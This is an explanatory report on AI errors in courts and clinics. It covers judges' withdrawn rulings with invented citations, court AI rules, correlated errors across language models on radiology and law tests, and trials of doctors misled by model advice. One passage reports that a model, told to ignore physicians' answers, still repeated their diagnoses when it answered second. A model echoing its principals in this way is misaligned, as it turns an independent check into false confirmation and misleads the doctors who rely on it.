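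Reuters (2025) reported that both judges said the rulings had gone out before their chambers' usual review. Wingate's drafts normally pass through several rounds of review, including a software check of citations, but the clerk's early draft went straight onto the public docket. Neals said his chambers had released a draft through "human error".

The litigants found the mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*. When they asked Wingate how the mistakes got into his order, he blamed "clerical errors" and would not explain further. Both judges gave a fuller account in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them.

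In these incidents, the drafts became rulings before the usual check, so it made no difference whether the judge and the model would have erred on the same cases. The incidents therefore don't show whether a judge who carefully reads a model's draft will find its mistakes.

Wingate now has a second person independently review every draft and has staff attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals put in writing a ban on law clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review. Printing the cases should expose an invented precedent, but it would not have exposed the four declarations in Wingate's order, because those were supposed to be in the case file. Neals's intern was already breaking a ban on AI, so the extra review probably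 matters more than the written policy.

Both sets of errors were also unusually easy to find. Litigants know who they are suing and what they have said, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a quotation. *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a blog written mostly by law professors, advises litigants to check every ruling against them for invented material, since that costs less than an appeal. This is good advice for people with lawyers, but people without lawyers filed 49% of last year's appeals in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story.

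A citation check would also miss a legal error like the one GPT-4o made in the accident experiment, because a ruling can cite only real cases, quote them accurately and still apply the wrong state's law.

### What happens to lawyers, and to judges

Judges can sanction lawyers who file invented citations, hold them in contempt or refer them to the state bar for discipline, according to a letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025). The sanctions fall under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes anyone who signs a court filing vouch that its legal claims have a basis. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had made up.

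Rule 11 does not apply to judges. Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings, explained themselves and changed their procedures. Grassley had told both in letters that judges "should be held to a higher standard" than lawyers, because their rulings bind people. When they replied, he praised their honesty and called for firmer policies. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the *ABA Journal* that trial judges are too busy to write every first draft themselves but remain responsible for the final opinion.

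Legal systems mostly leave judges' ordinary mistakes to appeal rather than punishing them, because judges who feared punishment might let whoever could punish them influence their decisions. But an invented precedent is not an ordinary mistake, and New York state senator Michelle Hinchey has proposed treating it as misconduct. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that her bill, introduced in November 2026, covers orders with "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how far the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction.

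Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session and says it would be the first of its kind in the country. An invented precedent would clearly fall within the bill's definition, but invented parties and declarations, which were much of what was wrong with Wingate's order, might not. A ruling that misapplied a real precedent on a model's advice would not fall within it either. The bill would give judges a strong reason to check citations but much less reason to question a model's conclusion.

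### Guidance for federal judges and rules in New York

Eleven days after Wingate's order appeared, the federal judiciary sent all its judges and staff interim guidance on AI, written by a task force of judges and court officials. The judiciary did not publish the text, but the Administrative Office summarised it for Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution in using it on new legal questions. Under the guidance, users should review and independently verify all AI output, and they remain accountable for it. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The guidance encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which its staff may use locally approved tools.

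These are recommendations, and they don't settle the hardest cases. A clerk who asks a model for a first draft has not handed over the decision, because the judge can still change it, but the draft already includes a proposed winner. Verifying that conclusion is much harder than the simple task of verifying a quotation, because the only real check is to work through the case again. Asking a second language model would be quicker, but that check is less independent than it seems because different models often give the same wrong answer.

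New York's state courts have binding rules. Employees may use AI tools on court devices only after completing a training course, and only tools on a list approved by the court system after vetting, the *Queens Daily Eagle* reports. This makes it less likely that an intern will research a ruling with an unapproved chatbot. It also gives the court system a central record of which tools its staff may use, which the federal guidance does not require.

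Lists of approved models tend to be short because vetting takes time and money, and a short list steers thousands of people towards the same few models. If one of those models misinterprets a New York statute, the same error could appear in trial courts across the state and in the appeal courts that review them. Letting each federal court choose its own tools may produce more variety, but only if the courts choose different ones, and a national authority would know less about what they had chosen.

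England and Wales combine published guidance with a tool for the whole judiciary. The senior judiciary first issued its guidance in December 2023. It makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, and it does not generally oblige them to disclose the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A 2025 update told judges that they could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices. A litigant there can read the rules, as an American litigant in federal court cannot, but may never learn whether a model contributed to the judgment. (The EU has chosen to regulate the software itself, classing some of the AI that judges use as high-risk.)

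The US federal rules are still temporary. *InternetUA* reports that by September 2026 the task force had 24 members and had produced 30 recommendations. Its chair, Judge Sidney Thomas, expected more within a year. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits now also use AI to check whether tens of thousands of appeal documents comply with their procedural rules. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit said that this software does not reject appeals and only helps the clerk's office tell people what to correct before they refile.

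### A proposed rule on AI evidence

AI output can also reach a court as evidence. When an expert witness uses an AI tool, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert's methods to be reliable, but the rule does not clearly apply to other witnesses. In a summary on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

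The federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a split between those who saw no problem yet and those, including the American Civil Liberties Union, who said such evidence was already turning up, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much.

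In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It prepared a new draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. Under this draft, the side offering the evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as independent tests. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

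Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis or the litigants before Neals and Wingate. It covers evidence at trial, but COMPAS was used at sentencing, where the rules of evidence do not apply, and a judge's own research is not evidence. Unlike the other rules, however, it could help courts beyond the one hearing the case. Once an expert has had to explain a tool's reliability in open court, lawyers elsewhere can use that testimony, and judges could treat a well-reasoned decision to exclude the tool as a warning.

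### Who is counting

Most of what is known about federal judges' use of AI comes from asking them. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Because more than three-quarters of the sample didn't reply, the true figures could be quite different. A survey of habits also can't connect a particular tool to a particular ruling.

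Errors are also hard to trace. In its letter, the Administrative Office said it knew "anecdotally" of judges taking action over filings by lawyers and litigants in which the use of AI was in question, but did not systematically track such cases nationally. *The Volokh Conspiracy* took this to mean that the office keeps no statistics on judges who withdraw rulings because of AI errors. The letter does not go that far, though it mentions no such statistics. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) notes that the best-known collection of cases involving invented material, the AI Hallucination Cases database, is the work of Damien Charlotin, a private lawyer in France.

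The task force was considering a website where courts could share their local rules and how they use AI. The site would help a supervisor see whether many courts used the same product. It would reveal mistakes only if courts also reported them, and judges have little incentive to do so. Hinchey's commission would investigate orders one judge at a time. It could notice that several judges had cited the same invented case, but only if it recorded the tool each had used and compared the files.

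Congress already requires the federal courts' Administrative Office to publish yearly figures on sanctions under Rule 9011, the bankruptcy courts' version of Rule 11. It could require a similar count of rulings that judges withdraw or correct because of AI errors, including the name and version of the tool and a description of the mistake. That count would miss errors that nobody notices. To find those, a court system would have to test its approved tools on cases with known answers, much as Posner and Saran did, and see which cases they all get wrong.

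## Thirty-four models answering the same radiology questions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Most of the questions describe a patient and a scan in words and ask for the diagnosis. The models came from seven families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and a hospital could run any of them on its own computers.

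Before any model took the test, a radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options by the harm it could do. An option is high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. One question describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel beside the heart. The correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because they would lead doctors to plan a different treatment. The third wrong option is not high-risk because it names an overlapping condition that would not in itself change the treatment.

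The first radiologist labeled 33% of the options high-risk. A second, less experienced radiologist labeled 69% high-risk, including 269 of the 289 the first had chosen. The rates below use the first radiologist's labels and would probably be higher with the second's.

Each model answered every question under six conditions, which differed only in the evidence that came with the question. These are the averages across the 34 models:

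| Evidence supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| A short explanation written by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |
| Passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report that an AI system compiled from Radiopaedia in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% |
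| As much retrieved text as the model could take in | 74.0% | 10.6% |

### The question that every model got wrong

The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models chose a high-risk wrong answer without added evidence. Those questions make up 7.5% of the test but, by the paper's counts, accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors.

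The models did worst on question 54, a case in paediatric neuroradiology. The correct answer was B, but all 34 models got it wrong, most often by choosing A, and 33 of them picked a high-risk option. If ten hospitals had each bought a different one of these models, all ten would have received a wrong diagnosis, and at least nine would have received a high-risk one.

When no model chooses the official answer, that answer may be wrong. This is harder to check for question 54 because licensing restrictions prevent its wording from being released publicly. But the share of models choosing a high-risk option fell from 97.1% to 41.2% when they were given the report compiled from Radiopaedia, so the published evidence seems to give at least some support to the official answer.

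### Why a vote could not fix it

Taking the majority answer from three models can't correct a mistake that all three share. Wind and colleagues tested majority voting with four fixed groups of three. Without added evidence, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. Voting also fails when two members share a mistake and outvote a third that is right.

One group combined the votes of Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which individually got 20.1%, 17.1% and 11.6% of questions wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have been wrong together on about 0.4% of questions, and the vote would have been right about 93% of the time. But they all chose the same wrong option on 7% of questions, and the vote was right only 85.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The vote also produced more high-risk errors (7.5%)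 than DeepSeek-R1 (5.5%).

Voting did beat the average of the 34 models, so it could still help a hospital that doesn't know which model is best. Asking one model the same question up to 20 times and taking its most common answer made almost no difference.

The Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues gave a similar result. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

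### What better evidence achieved

The radiologist's explanations helped far more than voting did. They raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. All 34 models improved on both measures.

But the radiologist who wrote the hints knew the correct answers. One question asks which statement about treating diseased arteries matches current guidelines. The correct option is that patients should take two anti-clotting drugs after receiving a stent, and the hint was that guidelines recommend two such drugs after a stent. A hospital could provide a hint like this only if it already knew the answer. The 94.1% is therefore an upper bound on what good evidence might do. Even with these hints, 22 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer to question 54.

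A hospital could use ordinary retrieval in practice, with software that searches a reference work for relevant passages and places them before the question. Retrieval raised accuracy to 76.0% and lowered high-risk errors to 9.6%. The explanations had raised accuracy about eight times as much and reduced high-risk errors about four times as much. With the multi-step reports, accuracy was higher than with ordinary retrieval, at 78.1%, but high-risk errors were slightly more common, at 10.3%.

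The reports also created new shared mistakes. Wind and colleagues produced one report per question and gave it to every model. On one neuroradiology question, 29.4% of the models chose a high-risk answer when given no evidence, 11.8% when given the retrieved passages, and 91.2% when given the report. On a chest question, all 34 models chose a high-risk answer after reading the report. The reports apparently led models from different developers to the same wrong answer. Hospitals that buy different models but connect them to the same reference service could have this problem too.

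### Consistent and wrong

If a model were unsure of its dangerous answers, a hospital could send those cases to a doctor. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times. The score is 100% if all the answers match and falls as they vary more. On a four-option question, a model that gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 scores about 88%.

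With no added evidence, the models' consistency scores averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk wrong ones. A rule that sent every answer scoring below 80% to a doctor would have missed roughly two-thirds of the high-risk errors, and more than three-quarters with the multi-step reports. More accurate models were no less confident when they were wrong. Consistency shows only that a model would give the same answer again, which it will also do if it has learned something false.

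### Do the strongest models also fail together?

Wind and colleagues tested only models they could run themselves, and 14 of the 34 had fewer than ten billion parameters, so their averages understate the performance a hospital could get from the best commercial systems. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) includes some of those systems. On 207 radiology cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made 22 errors and Google's Gemini 3.1 made 17, while the nine other models each made between 23 and 49. An AI judge classed 87.2% of the errors as plausible alternative diagnoses, which are presumably harder for a doctor to spot than absurd ones. But we can't tell from the error counts whether the models failed on the same cases.

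Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured shared errors directly, though in mathematics rather than medicine. The 67 models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Therefore, no vote among them, and no system for choosing between their answers, could score above 94.8% on these problems.

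The format of the questions mattered a great deal. Chen took 79 science questions on which at least one model had always been right when given options. With the options removed, every model failed on ten of them, or 12.7%. When there are four options, some model in a large group is likely to guess the right one. Doctors have no such list when they diagnose patients, so a multiple-choice test like RadSaFE-200 may understate how often every model misses the answer. But models that all fail on an open question may give different wrong answers, and a doctor who saw them disagree would at least have some warning.

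Chen also proves that comparing models two at a time can't establish how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one scenario, all three get the first question wrong, and a different model gets each of the other questions wrong. In a second scenario, no model gets the first question wrong, and a different pair gets each of the others wrong. In both scenarios, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on one, as expected if their errors were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first scenario and on none in the second. An auditor who compared hospitals only in pairs could not tell these situations apart.

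Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared mistakes. They had 15 models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% for different-family pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

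The reason lies in the formula for this share, the double-fault rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Changing supplier may lower ρ, but the first term depends only on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

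Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The method misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement, so it would not catch a misdiagnosis that both models make consistently.

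### Doctors miss different cases

No radiologists took the RadSaFE-200 test, and it involved no scans or patients, so its results can't show whether a doctor at work would catch the models' mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases with known answers. Physicians had submitted 40,762 responses to these cases. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for every case.

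To build mixed groups, the researchers matched every diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. If a doctor lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and a model lists heart failure and then asthma, equal weighting gives heart failure 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and asthma 0.5, so the group's first choice is heart failure. The researchers instead weighted each model, and the physicians collectively, by their accuracy on a fifth of the cases, and tested the groups on the rest.

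Groups that mixed doctors and models did better than individual doctors, individual models, and groups of only doctors or only models. Adding a model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor, provided the model was one of the two best. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually improved the result a little.

The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician had included it in about 30% of those. These published rates imply that adding one physician could raise the share of cases with the correct diagnosis on the list from 66% to at most 76%. For the weakest model, the share could rise from 46% to at most about 67%.

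Physicians' errors were still not independent of the best model's. Physicians missed 49% of the diagnoses, so if the errors had been independent, both would have missed the same diagnosis in about 17% of cases. The figures imply that this happened in about 24%, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. But two models agreed on the first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong.

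Forecasting shows a similar contrast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Zöller and colleagues used models that are now old, and the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, leaving out many routine ones. The researchers therefore regard their accuracy gains as an upper bound on what a clinic would see. The gains also depend on doctors and models answering separately. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial. The model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for independent confirmation,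 and doctors can also be swayed by a model's answer.

### Measuring the overlap in a hospital

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how often a model and its doctors are wrong on the same cases before it adopts the model. Doctors would record their diagnoses without seeing the model's, the model would work from the same information, and reviewers would compare both with the correct answer. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctors are wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. A hospital with this result should not count on the model as an independent check.

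They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the level expected from independent errors. But joint errors are rare, so the overlap is hard to measure. At the error rates in the example, even a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases, and those that could would have to start again after each major update to the model.

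Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison for its own cases. Hospitals could gather enough cases sooner by pooling their records, but the pooled figure might not hold for a particular hospital's doctors and patients.

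## Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Amoei and colleagues point out that guidance on medical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether the oversight is working. Zöller and colleagues compared doctors and models that had answered separately, but a doctor at work often sees the model's suggestion before deciding. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor with this bias will repeat some of the model's mistakes that he or she would not have made alone, so their errors will overlap more once the model is in use.

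### Errors planted on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

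Three physicians, who did not know which doctors had received the flawed advice, graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

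These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, at 28 to 37 points.

Every participant had access to ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial also can't measure the course's effect, because every participant had taken it. The course did not prevent the problem, but it may have reduced it.

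Long experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

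Because the AI system was fictitious, the experiment shows how radiologists react to a wrong suggestion, but not how often a real product would make one or whether its mistakes would fall on scans that radiologists already find difficult. Products in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on these ratings. Qazi's study has a similar limitation, because the researchers chose where to plant the errors.

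An accurate system gives doctors few mistakes to copy. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a real AI system that examines lung tissue but is not a language model. Only 0.6% of readings became less accurate after pathologists saw the system's output.

In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. But a mistaken model can affect every hospital that uses it, not just the one where a mistaken colleague works.

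A system can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.

### Mistakes the model made itself

A more realistic test uses errors that a language model made on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

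Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answer, they corrected 110 mistakes but abandoned 23 correct answers. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The decisions CORA got wrong test whether physicians work as a safeguard. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, a figure inferred from the published counts. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw its answer and in only 31 afterwards.

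The citations made a large difference. Physicians who had the right answer kept it 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong one, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. But a passage about the right disease or drug can easily look like proof even when it does not establish the answer.

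The same counts show that the physicians' errors overlapped more with CORA's after they saw its answers. Beforehand, both were wrong in 44 decisions, or 6.0%, compared with about 3.7% if their errors had been independent. Afterwards, both were wrong in 61 decisions, or 8.3%, even though the physicians' total errors fell from 215 to 128. Of the decisions the physicians got wrong, CORA was also wrong in about a fifth before they saw its answers and nearly half afterwards. Other clinics using the same system would be likely to share the errors that the physicians had in common with CORA.

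Stronger models would make fewer mistakes for doctors to copy. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on GPT-5, it answered 93.0% of a larger set of multiple-choice questions correctly.

Doctors and models can also arrive at the same wrong answer separately. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if not. The difference could be due to chance. Even so, the 38.8% suggests that doctors who appear to follow a model's wrong advice would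 often have made the same mistake without it, because the case was hard.

Overall, the assistant did help doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their final three 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

How a model presents its advice also affects whether doctors notice its mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. Some radiologists saw only a diagnosis from GPT-4, some saw a ranked list of five, and some saw step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no help, while the other two formats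 did not significantly improve accuracy.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time. Those who saw its ranked list of five plausible diseases gave the first entry between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The reasoning may have helped because radiologists could check each step against the scan, while the list gave them less to check.

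### Which of them answers first

A hospital can also choose whether the doctor or the model analyses a case first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers first, then pasted them into the model along with the case.

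Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 87%.

Whether the model answered before or after the doctor clearly affected its answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first, although it was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. The comparison was unplanned and covered only 29 cases from each group, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

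Whether the doctor or the model answers first, the first answer may influence the second and so weaken the check. Software could avoid this by sending the model only the facts of the case and hiding its answer until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis.

This might reduce accuracy somewhat, because physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But part of that gap may be due to the model repeating what physicians in the other group had told it. A trial in which physicians and the model gave their initial answers without seeing each other's would help settle this.

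### Benefits in trials and in working clinics

Access to a language model does not always help doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to NEJM Clinician, GPT-4 improved decisions about tests and treatment in a later trial with 92 physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis. However, the size of the benefit varied widely, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

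Most of these trials used written cases, but Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran theirs in 16 working clinics in Kenya. Their randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who practise after a three-year diploma. For half the officers, GPT-4o read the medical record as they filled it in and raised a green, yellow or red alert.

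Independent experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the model as more appropriate than those of officers without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers think any benefit is probably modest. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said in a University of Birmingham statement that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own, so even meaningfully better decisions may have only a small effect on outcomes.

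The Kenyan officers' main problem was underuse of good advice rather than excessive trust. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Since only 4.2% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow good advice fully.

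An earlier study covered 39,849 visits in the same network of clinics (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). According to Agweyu and colleagues, an almost identical tool improved record-keeping and adherence to clinical standards, which reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from image-reading systems, which are not language models. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. All the AI-supported readings used the same system, so it could have missed the same kind of cancer in thousands of women. But cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that any such misses did not outweigh the gain.

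Evidence about overtrust in real clinics is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish doctors' notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, so the doctors had probably not copied its assessments wholesale. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, junior doctors edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than physician-written ones, even though senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts.

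### A traffic light for doubtful advice

If doctors can't tell which advice is wrong, a second system might warn them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians trained in AI and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians were shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

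However, planted errors probably make the traffic light look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's answers, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a model makes an error of its own, other models often make the same one, and the doctor might then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Testing the traffic light on ChatGPT's natural mistakes would show how often this happens.

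### Counting the errors a doctor and a model share

The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose, which they have not yet carried out in a hospital, would also show how many of a model's errors the doctors could catch. Their invented example of 1,000 cases breaks down like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
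| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, they would coincide in about seven of every 1,000 cases (0.095 × 0.075). The 15 shared errors are just over twice that, although the correlation between the errors is only about 0.10. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the number of cases in which the safeguard fails.

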